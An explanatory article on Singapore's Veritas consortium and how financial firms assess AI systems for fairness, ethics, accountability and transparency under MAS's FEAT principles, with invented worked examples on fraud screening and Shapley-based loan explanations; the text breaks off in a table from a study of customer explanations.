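# Veritas phases two and three: assessing financial AI for ethics, accountability and transparency in Singapore

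## What a Veritas assessment covers, who does it and whether it is required

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, set up the Veritas consortium in 2019 to give banks and insurers a way to check their AI systems against public principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). In a Veritas assessment, a firm works through a checklist that covers one system from design to monitoring, gathering evidence as it goes.

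MAS issued the FEAT principles on 12 November 2018. Its announcement, *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (Mondo Visione, 2018), presents them as guidance for firms that offer financial products and services. MAS hoped better internal governance of data would raise public trust in AI as more firms adopted it.

The principles apply to "artificial intelligence and data analytics" (AIDA), which MAS defines as technologies that assist or replace human decision-making. The definition covers both a neural network that approves loans on its own and a simple statistical score that a loan officer reads before deciding. The people and firms that such decisions affect, or may affect, are called "data subjects".

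### The fourteen principles

The original wording is in an annex to ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from the United Nations telecommunications agency. In paraphrase, the principles are these:

| Area | No. | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1 | AIDA-driven decisions do not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups, unless the firm can justify those decisions. |
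| | 2 | The firm can justify its use of personal attributes as inputs. |
| | 3 | The firm regularly reviews and validates its data and models for accuracy and relevance, and to reduce unintentional bias. |
| | 4 | The firm regularly reviews decisions to check that models behave as intended. |
| Ethics | 5 | The use of AIDA fits the firm's ethical standards, values and codes of conduct. |
| | 6 | AIDA-driven decisions meet at least the ethical standards that apply to human ones. |
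| Accountability | 7 | An appropriate internal authority approves the use of AIDA. |
| | 8 | The firm answers for models it buys as well as models it builds. |
| | 9 | The firm keeps its management and board aware of its use of AIDA. |
| | 10 | Data subjects have channels for enquiries, appeals and requests for review. |
| | 11 | When it reviews a decision, the firm takes account of verified and relevant data that the data subject adds. |
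| Transparency | 12 | The firm tells data subjects, without waiting for them to ask, that it uses AIDA. |
| | 13 | On request, the firm explains which data it used about a person and how they affected the decision. |
| | 14 | On request, the firm explains what consequences the decision may have for that person. |

The fairness principles contain no outright ban. An insurer may use age to set premiums and charge older customers more, provided it can justify both the use of age and the higher premium. Under the transparency principles, only the general disclosure in principle 12 is automatic, and firms need to give explanations only to customers who ask for them.

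### Why the principles left firms unsure what to do

A bank trying to follow principle 1 in 2018 would have had to decide how to test whether a group was "systematically disadvantaged". Suppose it receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, and 800 people in the first group and 600 in the second would repay. A perfectly accurate model approves exactly those people. It passes a test that compares how the model treats people who would repay, because it approves all of them in both groups, but it fails a test that compares overall approval rates, which are 80% and 60%. To bring both rates to 70%, the bank would have to refuse 100 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 100 in the second who would not. Both tests are reasonable readings of the principle, and its wording does not settle which one the bank should use.

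In *Fairness assessment framework for AI systems in finance*, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body and a core member of the consortium, noted that the principles give no guidance on which of the many fairness measures is appropriate, if any is, and that any answer depends on ethical judgement. MAS had seen the problem too. According to the institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness*, MAS began the work by asking, if society demands fairness of a bank's AI, "what is the bank to actually do?"

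Ethics is no easier to assess. Principle 5 ties an AI system to the firm's values, but a typical code of conduct lists values such as integrity or care for customers, and a data scientist cannot test a model for integrity. Someone first has to turn the value into a specific commitment about the system, then decide how to measure whether the system meets it.

### The consortium and its papers

MAS announced Veritas at the Singapore FinTech Festival in 2019, as part of the national AI strategy. In slides published by Télécom Paris (2021), Li Xuchun of MAS described the aim as a standardised, modular method for putting FEAT into practice, with accompanying open-source code.

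The first phase dealt only with fairness and ended in January 2021 with two papers and code. *Veritas Initiative Addresses Implementation Challenges In The Responsible Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a MAS release reproduced by Mondo Visione, describes a five-part method and two trial uses, credit risk scoring and customer marketing. A small core group did much of the work. The Gradient Institute lists the group's members as itself, the AI firm Element AI, the insurer IAG's Firemark Labs, the consultancy EY, and the banks HSBC and UOB.

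In February 2022 the consortium, by then 27 members strong, extended the method to all four areas and published five papers. Mondo Visione (2022) carries the announcement. The numbering continues from the two papers of phase one, which is why the set begins at 3:

| Paper | Content |
|---|---|
| Document 3 | The overall method and the FEAT checklist, which firms use while they develop software |
| Document 3A | Fairness: a revised version of the phase-one method, for setting fairness objectives, identifying personal attributes and finding unintentional bias |
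| Document 3B | Ethics and accountability |
| Document 3C | Transparency |
| Document 4 | Case studies |

Document 3 is best read first because it sets the order in which a firm uses the next three documents. Document 4 shows what a real firm's answers look like.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI* reports that the consortium planned to follow the papers with more cases and with pilots inside member firms. Those arrived in June 2023, along with version 2.0 of the consortium's software, the Veritas Toolkit. By then the consortium had 31 members. The emphasis then moved to adoption. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* describes plans for training in responsible AI, and MAS's work with software vendors to build the toolkit into products that financial firms already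 buy.

### The procedure, step by step

Document 3 sets out one sequence for all four areas, so a firm does not have to run four separate reviews of the same model. A bank that wants to score personal loan applications would follow it roughly as described below.

Step 0 is firm-wide setup that comes before work on any particular system. The bank decides which values its AI systems must respect, who may approve a system, what the board needs to be told, and how to rate the stakes of a decision. Otherwise, each project team will answer these questions differently, and the mortgage team may ban an input that the credit card team uses.

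Assessment of the loan model itself begins at Step 1, context and design. The team states what the model is for, how much of the decision it will make, who could gain or lose from it, and what fair treatment would mean for those people. Doing this early is useful because a team that chooses its fairness measure before it has results cannot pick the one that makes the model look best.

In Step 2, the team traces the source of each data input, looks for groups that the records leave out or misrepresent, and writes down its justification for using any personal attribute. Lending data have a well-known gap because the bank has no repayment record for the people it refused. If its loan officers were once too strict with some group, the data contain few of the borrowers whose repayment would show the mistake.

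In Step 3 the developers build the model and the firm validates it. The team tests the model's accuracy, measures outcomes for the groups it identified in Step 1, and checks that it can explain individual decisions. An internal authority then decides whether the model may go live, as principle 7 requires.

Step 4, deployment and monitoring, has no end date. The bank tells customers that it uses AIDA and opens channels for questions and appeals. It keeps checking whether the model still performs as it did in validation, because loan applicants in a recession differ from those in a boom.

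Each area has its own checklist items within this sequence, such as EA1 to EA8 for ethics and accountability and T1 to T17 for transparency. Another thirteen generic items, G1 to G13, cover the groundwork common to every area, so a team can describe its system once and refer back to that description.

The consortium recommends that a firm start with ethics and accountability, and then work on fairness and transparency side by side. The loan example shows why ethics and accountability come first. The bank could not calculate whether to equalise approval rates or the treatment of creditworthy applicants. It had to decide what it owed its applicants, and someone with authority had to take responsibility for the decision. If the fairness testing came first, a data scientist would in effect make that choice by picking a metric.

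Fairness and transparency belong together because assessing each requires findings from the other. When a fairness test shows that a model refuses women more often than men, the team has to know which inputs drive the refusals before it can justify or correct them. The same knowledge lets the bank explain a refusal to a customer. An explanation may also show that a postcode carries a lot of weight, which is a reason to test whether it is standing in for ethnicity.

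### Who does the work

Four parties share the assessment. The developer builds the system and supplies most of the technical evidence. The system owner, usually someone in the business line that uses the model, is responsible for the system and the decisions it drives. The assessor reviews the answers and judges whether the evidence supports them. The institution sets the policies in Step 0 and bears the consequences of a poor assessment.

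The developer and the assessor should be different people. Many checklist answers are matters of judgement, such as whether a disadvantage is "justified", and a developer with a launch date to meet has an incentive to decide that it is. The method offers little protection if the assessor simply accepts the developer's answer. Readers of a finished assessment should therefore check who signed it and to whom that person reports.

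When a firm buys a model, the vendor is the developer and may refuse to say what data it used, but under principle 8 the firm is still accountable for the result. To complete Steps 2 and 3, the system owner has to secure access to documentation or test results in the contract, because the firm will have little leverage to get it afterwards.

### How materiality sets the depth

A large bank may run hundreds of models, and it cannot study all of them as closely as it studies its credit scores. The FEAT document therefore lets a firm scale its effort to the decision's materiality, meaning how much is at stake. The factors include how far the firm relies on AIDA, how complex the model is, how automated the decision is, how severe and likely the harm would be, and what recourse people have.

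The loan model rates high on nearly all of these. A wrong refusal can mean that someone loses a business or can't repair their home, and if no human looks at the case, nobody will notice the error unless the applicant complains. The loan model therefore needs the full checklist, an assessor from outside the project, fairness tests on several groups, and frequent monitoring. A model that routes customers' emails to the cards team or the mortgage team rates low. A mistake delays the customer briefly, and the employee who opens the message corrects it. A page of documentation and a yearly look at the error rate would be proportionate.

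The type of application is a poor guide to the rating. A marketing model that picks the picture in an advertisement is probably harmless, but a marketing model may also decide who hears about a cheap loan, and the people it passes over will never know there was a decision to appeal. The consortium chose customer marketing and credit scoring as its first two fairness cases.

The firm rates its own systems, which is a weakness. A low rating saves the firm work, but it also leads to a lighter review, which is the least likely to show that the rating was wrong. A sensible safeguard is to have someone other than the system owner confirm the rating, and to repeat the rating whenever the model gains a new use.

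### Whether a firm has to do it

No law requires a financial firm in Singapore to carry out a Veritas assessment. The FEAT principles are not binding, and the checklist in Document 3 is optional. But a firm that adopts FEAT should have evidence available on demand, whether or not it used the checklist to produce it.

Supervision has since become firmer. On 7 October 2026 MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations: overseeing AI with clear accountabilities, managing its risks across the life cycle, managing risks from third-party AI, and applying the guidelines in proportion to risk. According to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026),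 the board and senior management are responsible for oversight and have to set the firm's risk appetite, frameworks and policies.

Firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* places oversight and risk management systems under the first date, and life cycle controls and capabilities under the second. The detailed testing of individual models, where Veritas is most useful, falls mainly under the later date.

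Breaching MAS guidelines is not a criminal offence and carries no civil penalty. However, MAS can consider how well a firm has followed them when it rates the firm's risk, and most banks will want to avoid having to justify ignoring them to their supervisor.

The new guidelines overlap a good deal with the older FEAT principles. MAS intended them to complement FEAT, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's note on the consultation draft of November 2025. The Edge Singapore reported that, in the draft, MAS asked firms to keep an up-to-date inventory of their AI, to rate each use by impact, complexity and reliance, and to apply controls that included fairness, transparency and human oversight. The rating is close to FEAT's concept of materiality. The guidelines also carry forward Principle 8 by holding firms accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according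 to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

A completed Veritas file should therefore be useful evidence, but it does not amount to compliance, because it documents one system and an inventory has to cover the whole firm. Conversely, a firm that worked only from the four main expectations could miss a customer's right to question a decision, the subject of principles 10 and 11, because none of the four mentions it.

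In March 2026, MAS also published a toolkit from Project MindForge, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes a handbook on running an AI risk framework for traditional AI, generative AI and agents. A supplement of case studies accompanies the handbook. Veritas was developed around models that score and classify people, so a firm with a loan model can still follow its steps closely. For a system that writes to customers or acts on their accounts, the MindForge handbook is the better starting point. MAS regards the guidance on agents as unfinished, and Tan reports that it will consult the industry again in 2027 on what more is needed.

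## How to assess ethics and accountability

To assess ethics and accountability, a firm states its commitments to the people an AI system affects, puts a named person in charge of each one, and measures whether it keeps them. Document 3B explains this method, which covers principles 5 to 11, from fitting AI to the firm's values to hearing customers' appeals. UOB, the insurer AXA and the consultancy Accenture developed the method and applied it to insurance fraud detection and bank marketing, according to Mondo Visione.

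### From a value to a measurement

The firm works through five stages. It starts with its values and identifies the core concepts that give them meaning. It uses these concepts to write principles, which describe in general terms how it will behave. It then makes commitments about one system and sets a specification for each, which is the measurable condition that shows whether the firm is keeping that commitment.

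Take an insurer that lists respect for customers among its values. Its chain for a fraud model might look like this:

| Stage | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Value | Respect for customers |
| Core concept | Due consideration: looking at a person's circumstances before acting against them |
| Principle | We do not act against a customer on suspicion alone. |
| Commitment | An investigator examines every claim the model flags before we refuse it. |
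| Specification | In a monthly sample of 50 refusals, every file contains the investigator's dated reasons, which cite evidence other than the model's score. |

An auditor can check the last row in an afternoon, but each row involves a choice. The same insurer could have interpreted respect as autonomy and committed to telling customers more about how it handles claims. The firm should record why it took each step, so that an assessor who disagrees can identify the step they dispute.

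Medicine went through the same process long before AI. *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (Basl, Sandler and Tiell, 2021) uses informed consent as its model. Doctors value respect for persons, which they understand as autonomy, and they protect autonomy by requiring consent. Consent requires that the patient receive the relevant information, understand it, and decide without pressure. Hospitals meet these conditions through practices such as giving the information in the patient's first language.

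Their report ends with nearly the same chain as Document 3B, from values through concepts, principles and commitments to a specification. It came out in August 2021, during the consortium's work on phase two. Basl and Sandler are philosophers at Northeastern University in Boston, and Tiell, the contributing editor, worked at Accenture. Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers team up with Accenture to offer a road map* describes an earlier collaboration between the two institutions, a guide to setting up AI ethics committees. Accenture describes the Veritas method as a framework for articulating "ethical commitments, concepts of justice, and principles", which is close to the philosophers' vocabulary. A connection is plausible, but Basl and colleagues mention neither Veritas nor MAS, and Accenture's involvement in both projects does not prove that one document drew on the other.

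Each commitment also needs an owner and a second person who holds the owner to account. The owner must be able to change whatever would cause the firm to break the commitment. For the fraud model, that could be the head of claims, who can hire investigators or tell the developers to flag fewer people. A data scientist would be a poor choice because they can't speed up slow investigations. The second person must receive the figures on a fixed date and have the power to suspend the model if the figures are bad. The arrangement achieves very little if this person reports to the owner.

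### The eight checklist items

Items EA1 to EA4 concern the whole firm, and EA5 to EA8 concern a particular system. The two right-hand columns below are suggestions for judging an answer, not the consortium's wording.

| Item | Subject | Evidence that should satisfy an assessor | A box-ticking answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA1 | Values | A list the board approved, and a project the firm changed or dropped because of it | A link to the code of conduct |
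| EA2 | Principles | Statements precise enough that a proposed system could breach one | "We use AI responsibly" |
| EA3 | Core concepts | Definitions with examples from the firm's own products | A dictionary definition of "justice" |
| EA4 | Training | Exercises in which staff had to find the problem in a case, with their results | Attendance figures for an online module |
| EA5 | Statement for the system | Commitments with specifications, owners and overseers, dated before the test results | The firm's principles, pasted under the system's name |
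| EA6 | Priorities | A ranking of the commitments, tried out on a case where two of them conflict | "All our commitments matter equally" |
| EA7 | Use of recourse | Numbers of enquiries, appeals and reversals, and a check on people who did not appeal | An email address and a report of no complaints |
| EA8 | Revision of commitments | Old and new versions, with the reason for each change and the name of whoever approved it | A yearly signature on the same document |

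A firm answers EA1 to EA4 once and reuses the answers, so someone assessing a single system may be tempted to skip them. A quick test is to ask the project team which value one of its EA5 commitments comes from. If nobody can answer, the team probably wrote its commitments first and then found values to match.

EA3 prevents a practical problem, although it looks like the most academic item. Basl and colleagues explain that justice can mean equal treatment, equal opportunity or priority for the worst off, and that these can require different things. A bank's lending team might read it as applying one cut-off score to everybody, while its marketing team reads it as reaching customers whom the bank used to neglect. Both teams would report that they comply with the bank's principle of justice. Basl and colleagues also argue that this work needs ethical expertise, business knowledge and technical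 skill, which is a reason to check who attended the meetings behind EA3 and EA5.

The date on the EA5 statement matters for the same reason that a team should choose its fairness measure before it sees any results. EA6 matters most when a firm has several good commitments and can't keep all of them in full. For example, an insurer may promise to pay honest claims quickly and also to keep fraud from pushing up premiums. Investigating more claims helps limit fraud but delays payment of some honest claims. If the insurer hasn't ranked these commitments, whoever sets the model's threshold decides between them.

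EA8 has a less obvious risk, which is that revising a commitment is also the easiest way to hide a failure. If an insurer misses its target in March and relaxes it in April, the file shows compliance from April onwards. Commitments do have to change, though. Medicine is still revising informed consent decades after adopting it, and Basl and colleagues conclude that no organisation can settle these questions once and move on. The assessor should read the versions in order and look for targets that the insurer relaxed soon after a bad result.

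### The AXA and UOB cases

The consortium tried the method on two types of system. The insurance case, with AXA as the insurer on the team, was about detecting suspicious claims. IBS Intelligence's *MAS announces successful conclusion of the first phase of Veritas initiative* says this case was chosen because insurers put a lot of staff time into traditional fraud detection, which AIDA could make faster and more effective. The subject also suits an ethics assessment because a fraud flag is close to an accusation, and most people who make a claim have just had an accident, an illness or a burglary.

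The bank case concerned customer marketing, with UOB as the bank. MAS had wanted a marketing case since phase one. OpenGov Asia reported at the time that the systems should recommend the right product to the right customer at the right time. That aim leaves open whether a product is "right" because the customer benefits from it or because the customer is likely to buy it, and for an expensive loan the two can come apart. A bank could settle the matter with a commitment not to promote loans to people already struggling with debt. Its specification might cap the share of borrowers from the campaign who miss a payment within six months. (This commitment is an illustration, and not one of UOB's.)

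MAS named the two cases when it announced the papers but gave no measures or findings from either. The announcement is therefore evidence that the team applied the method, but not that customers were better off. Readers looking for results in Document 4 should first check where the data came from. Swiss Re, which worked with Accenture on the life insurance case in the same phase, used a hypothetical insurer and synthetic data, so a case published by the consortium may not describe a live system. Unless the AXA and UOB studies identify real claims or customers as their source, their figures are best read as illustrations of how to fill in the checklist.

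### A fraud model, worked through

The insurer in this example and all its figures are invented. Its model screens 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent:

| | Model flags | Model clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The developers can truthfully report that the model catches 80% of fraud and clears 95% of honest claims. Yet 490 of the 650 claimants it flags, about 75%, are honest, because fraud is rare and 5% of 9,800 honest claims is far more than 80% of 200 fraudulent ones. Overall accuracy would be a useless specification here, because the model classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, while a model that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

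The model flags three honest customers for every fraudster, so treating a flag as proof would wrong most of the people flagged. The insurer therefore commits that **an honest customer whose claim is flagged will be paid almost as quickly as anyone else**. The head of claims is accountable for this commitment. The chief risk officer sees the figures every month and can suspend the model.

The specification requires investigators to clear, within five working days, at least 90% of the flagged claims that the insurer eventually pays. If the insurer pays all 490 honest claims, investigators must clear at least 441 of them on time.

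This is a reasonable target, but it counts only claims that the insurer pays. If the investigators wrongly refuse 60 of the honest claimants, those 60 drop out of the calculation, and 387 prompt payments out of 430 are now enough to meet the target. An investigator could even improve the score by refusing the slow, difficult claims. The insurer therefore also needs recourse, so that it can find the people it refused by mistake.

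The insurer's recourse measure is a right of appeal. Each refusal letter explains how to appeal, and someone who took no part in the refusal decides the appeal within ten working days. That person considers any new evidence the customer sends, such as a repair invoice. The insurer records how many people appeal and how many succeed. The transparency assessment covers how much the letter should reveal about a fraud model.

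Now suppose the investigators refuse all 160 fraudulent claims that the model caught, along with the 60 honest ones. The outcome depends heavily on how easy the appeal is to find:

| | Appeal route in small print | Appeal route on the first page |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 220 | 220 |
| Appeals | 3 | 66 |
| Successful appeals | 2 | 48 |
| Honest claimants still unpaid | 58 | 12 |

The left-hand column would look better in a board report because it shows only three appeals from 10,000 claims, but 58 honest people have lost their money. Some never found out how to appeal, and others may have assumed that a company that suspected them of fraud would not listen. In the right-hand column, the 48 successful appeals mean that the investigators got more than a fifth of their refusals wrong, but the insurer has learned of most of its mistakes and corrected them.

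The insurer therefore can't tell from the number of appeals alone whether recourse works. It should also have a fresh investigator review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. In a sample of 50, the insurer would expect to find about 13 wrong refusals in the left-hand case and about 4 in the right-hand one.

An appeal also depends on the insurer's records. To reconsider a refusal, the second investigator needs to know what data the model had at the time, which version was running and what the first investigator concluded. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026), a study of financial AI that acts with little human involvement, warns that a system can pass fairness audits across a whole portfolio even when the firm cannot substantiate individual decisions. It proposes that firms delegate to AI only the decisions they keep enough evidence to defend. Under that rule, this insurer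 would not let the model refuse claims by itself until the claims department could reconstruct any refusal.

The example also shows why the insurer needs an answer to EA6. Suppose it raises the threshold, and the model flags 120 fraudulent claims and 180 honest ones. The insurer then investigates 310 fewer honest people, but 40 more frauds get through, and honest policyholders pay for them in their premiums. Of the people flagged, 60% are still honest. The insurer has to decide how much extra fraud it will accept to spare an honest customer suspicion.

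### Whether the method makes ethics measurable

MAS said in 2022 that the method lets firms carry out "quantifiable measurement of ethical practices" in addition to their existing qualitative practices. Its fintech chief made a stronger claim in 2020, calling Veritas a mathematical way to validate systems against FEAT, according to OpenGov Asia.

The 2022 claim is partly right. The fictional insurer turned a value that nobody could test into a target it could fail to meet, which is an improvement on a code of conduct. But meeting the target would show only that the insurer had kept its promise, not that the promise was good enough.

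An insurer that promises to clear 90% of honest flagged claims within five days but clears only 85% in that time fails its assessment. Another that promises to clear 90% within sixty days and clears 99% passes, even though its customers may wait weeks longer for their money. The second insurer can get the better result without falsifying anything, by setting an easier target.

This weakness began with the FEAT principles. As The Edge Singapore reported, in 2019 they defined neither the minimum threshold a system should meet nor how to verify that it had met it. Document 3B gives firms a way to verify this, but they still choose the threshold themselves.

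Verification has limits too. Basl and colleagues point out that the data a firm needs may not exist, that some considerations of justice cannot be expressed mathematically, and that some require a person to take responsibility for the decision. An auditor can count how many refusal files contain an investigator's reasons, but only someone who knows about claims can judge whether those reasons are good. The consortium's first software release reflected this difference by concentrating on fairness, which has established metrics. According to Mondo Visione, version 2.0 was the first to include the ethics and accountability method.

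Where a checklist leaves room for judgement, assessors may also disagree. *Maturity²* (2026) found this problem in models for rating how readily an organisation can replace its encryption. One model requires "adequate resources" but does not define "adequate" or specify what evidence would prove it, so two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same organisation. The model that did best on this point had scales from 1 to 10 and example scorecards with comments. For its Veritas assessments, a bank could similarly keep a few past answers to each item as examples, with the mark each received and the reason. It could also occasionally have two assessors mark the same file separately to see how much their marks differ.

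The main defence of letting firms set their own standards is that one standard would not suit them all. Basl and colleagues compare a private financial company with a public social service agency. Both start from the equal worth of people. For the company, fairness requires at least non-discrimination, equal treatment and equal access. The agency exists to help particular groups, so it may also have to presume that applicants are eligible and seek out people who have not applied. Basl and colleagues conclude that nobody can write a general standard of justice or transparency and then apply it to every use of AI. In insurance, for example, taking five days to handle a claim might be slow for a stolen phone but unrealistic for a warehouse fire.

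That is a good reason for MAS not to have set one number for every system, but a much weaker reason for two insurers to hold themselves to very different standards on the same kind of car claim. An honest driver needs the money equally soon from either. Basl and colleagues want an organisation to justify its compromises and to include the communities most affected when it decides which principles apply, rather than choose whatever it likes.

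An assessor can apply the same test by questioning the firm's commitment as well as its score. The firm should be able to explain why it chose five days or sixty, what its competitors promise, and what customers said when it asked them. Whatever the firm commits to, Principle 6 also requires AI-driven decisions to meet at least the ethical standards that apply to human decisions. If the hypothetical insurer's staff used to flag 200 honest claims in every 10,000 and the model flags 490, the insurer has to defend the increase, even if its own target allows 500.

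## How to assess transparency

To assess transparency, a firm works out who needs an explanation of its AI system, chooses a way to produce one, and checks that the explanation matches what the model does. Document 3C sets out the method. Standard Chartered, HSBC and Truera wrote it, and Mondo Visione reports that they tried it on credit scoring and customer marketing. Truera, which made software for explaining models, also co-led the working group, according to FinTech Futures. The company therefore helped write a standard that could create demand for its own product, but firms can instead use the explanation functions in the free Veritas Toolkit.

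The method covers external transparency, which is what customers learn under principles 12 to 14, and internal transparency, which is what people inside the firm can see. A firm using it decides whether customers need an explanation, who inside the firm needs one, which explanation method to use and how accurate it must be. For a model that sorts incoming emails, a firm could reasonably conclude that customers need no explanation.

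The seventeen checklist items fall into five groups. The right-hand column suggests what an assessor could ask for and is not the consortium's wording.

| Items | Subject | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| T1–T5 | Firm-wide standards | A rule for which decisions customers can have explained, and the name of whoever approves exceptions |
| T6–T10 | Choices for each system | A list of who needs an explanation, the method chosen for each reader, and the error the firm will tolerate |
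| T11–T13 | Internal reports and review | A report on the model, with the reviewer's objections and the developer's replies |
| T14–T16 | Customer communication, staff training and terms | Letters the firm has tried out on customers, and recordings of staff answering questions about them |
| T17 | Upkeep after launch | Dated checks that explanations still match the current model |

### Choosing an explanation for each reader

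A global explanation describes how a model behaves across everyone it scores, and a local one describes why it produced a particular result. A bank's global explanation might show that card use affects its loan scores more than any other input. The local explanation for an applicant who has paid several bills late could still show that late payments affected that applicant's score most.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, matches global and local explanations to different readers. Developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while a customer asking about a credit decision needs a local one. A complaints handler at the bank also needs a local explanation, since a chart of the whole loan book won't help with an individual case.

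Some models need no separate explanation tool. A small decision tree is a series of if-then rules, so a validator can follow an application through it by hand. For models too complex to follow in this way, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe three common techniques:

- SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, using Shapley values.
- LIME makes small changes to the applicant's data, watches how the predictions move, and fits a simpler model to the results.
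- A counterfactual explanation finds the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome.

SHAP suits a validator who wants to explain the whole prediction. A refused applicant may find a counterfactual more useful, because it describes something they might be able to change.

### A Shapley explanation, worked through

In this invented example, a bank's model predicts that an applicant has a 20% chance of defaulting. The average prediction for all applicants is 8%, and the bank refuses anyone at 13% or above. The model's inputs are late payments, card use and how long the applicant has been a customer.

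The software has to divide the 12-point gap between 8% and 20% among the inputs. It takes some facts from the applicant, fills in the rest from other people in the comparison group, and averages the model's predictions. It repeats this for every combination:

| Facts taken from the applicant | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Late payments | 13% |
| High card use | 12% |
| Long tenure | 7% |
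| Late payments and high card use | 21% |
| Late payments and long tenure | 12% |
| High card use and long tenure | 11% |
| All three | 20% |

The effect of late payments depends on which facts the software has already added. On their own, they raise the prediction from 8% to 13%, or 5 points. Added after high card use, they raise it from 12% to 21%, or 9 points, because in this model the two together raise the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects. The software can add three facts in six orders. Late payments contribute 5 points in three of them and 9 in the other three, so their Shapley value is the average, 7 points.

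The same calculation gives high card use 6 points and long tenure −1. The shares add up to the prediction of 20 (8 + 7 + 6 − 1).

The bank could then write to the applicant: "We declined your application mainly because our records show that you have made late payments and are using a large share of your card limit. If either is wrong, please tell us and we will look again."

Before the bank tells an applicant what would have changed the decision, it should run the model again on the altered application, because advice taken directly from the Shapley values can be wrong. Subtracting the 6 points for card use from 20% leaves 14%, which suggests that the bank would have refused the applicant even with typical card use. But the table gives 12% for someone with typical card use and the same late payments and tenure, which is below the cut-off.

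### How an explanation can be wrong

The software needs only eight averages for three inputs but would need more than a billion for thirty, so it often samples some of the orders and estimates the rest. Suppose it samples four orders in the loan example and, by chance, adds late payments before card use in three of them. Late payments now get 6 points and card use gets 7, so the letter would give the wrong main reason, even though the shares still add up to 20%. Card use comes out on top 31% of the time with four random orders, but less than 1% of the time with a hundred.

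Checking that the shares add up would therefore miss the error. A better test is to repeat the calculation with different random samples and see whether the main reasons change. For a small model, the bank can also calculate the exact shares for some cases and compare them with the estimates.

The choice of comparison group can change the explanation even when the arithmetic is exact. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with people it approved, whose average prediction is 4%. Few of them use much of their card limit, so card use now contributes 9 points, late payments 8 and tenure −1. The prediction is still 20%, but card use has become the main reason.

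Both explanations are correct, but the original shows why this person looks riskier than a typical applicant, while the new one shows why they look riskier than the people who got loans. The comparison with approved borrowers seems more useful for a refusal letter, although a bank could defend either choice. The bank should choose before it sees the results and use the same comparison group for every applicant. Otherwise, its staff could pick whichever reason is easiest to defend.

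American lenders must send a notice when they refuse credit. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online book, similarly finds that Shapley values can support the reasons stated in these notices if the lender specifies the comparison group carefully, sorts the inputs into ranges that make the reasons easy to understand, and documents the procedure.

Document 3C makes accuracy one of the choices for each system, and an assessor should ask what the firm means by it. An explanation can closely match the model even when the model is wrong about the applicant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A claim that explanations are "95% accurate" means little until the firm says what it compared them with. For refusal letters, a useful measure is how often the main reasons stay the same when the firm repeats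 the calculation.

### What goes in the internal report

A validator needs enough detail to repeat the calculation and disagree with it. The bank's report on the same applicant might contain the following:

| Entry | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused by model version 4.2; prediction 20%, cut-off 13% |
| Comparison group | All applicants from the past year; average prediction 8% |
| Contributions | Late payments +7, high card use +6, long tenure −1 |
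| Calculation | Exact, using all eight combinations |
| Sensitivity | Card use becomes the main reason if the comparison group is approved borrowers |
| Source of data | Credit bureau for late payments and card use; the bank's own records for tenure |
| Reviewer's question | Are we penalising people whose card limits are low because they are new to the country? |

The reviewer's question matters because someone with a low limit can use most of it while owing very little. A Shapley value can show that card use raised the score, but not whether that is fair. Before phase two, Standard Chartered had worked with Truera on software for detecting bias. The bank's announcement, *Partnering with Truera to tackle unjust bias in AI-assisted decision making*, says the software identifies the variables behind risk scores and searches for seemingly neutral ones that act as proxies for race or gender.

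The reviewer should also have the authority to send the model back for changes. If every review in the file ends in approval with no changes, an assessor should ask to see any objections the reviewers raised.

### Whether explanations help customers

One argument for explaining decisions to customers is that someone who understands a decision can spot a mistake in it. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the University of Warwick, tested this with 8,860 UK adults recruited online. Each participant saw five invented credit applications. For each one, they imagined they were the applicant and accepted or challenged the algorithm's decision. They earned money for correct answers.

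Two of the five decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm used a false record of a debt collection. In another, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of their debt collection record. In the third, it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The "data list" showed all the information available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used it. The "factors" version showed only the inputs the algorithm considered, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt. A third version added sources and averages to the factors, and a fourth also gave the exact decision rule. The table gives the result for the data list and the difference, in percentage points, for each of the others:

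| | Data list | Factors | Factors and data | Factors, data and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the false record | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the failure to use relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Said the information was sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
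| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

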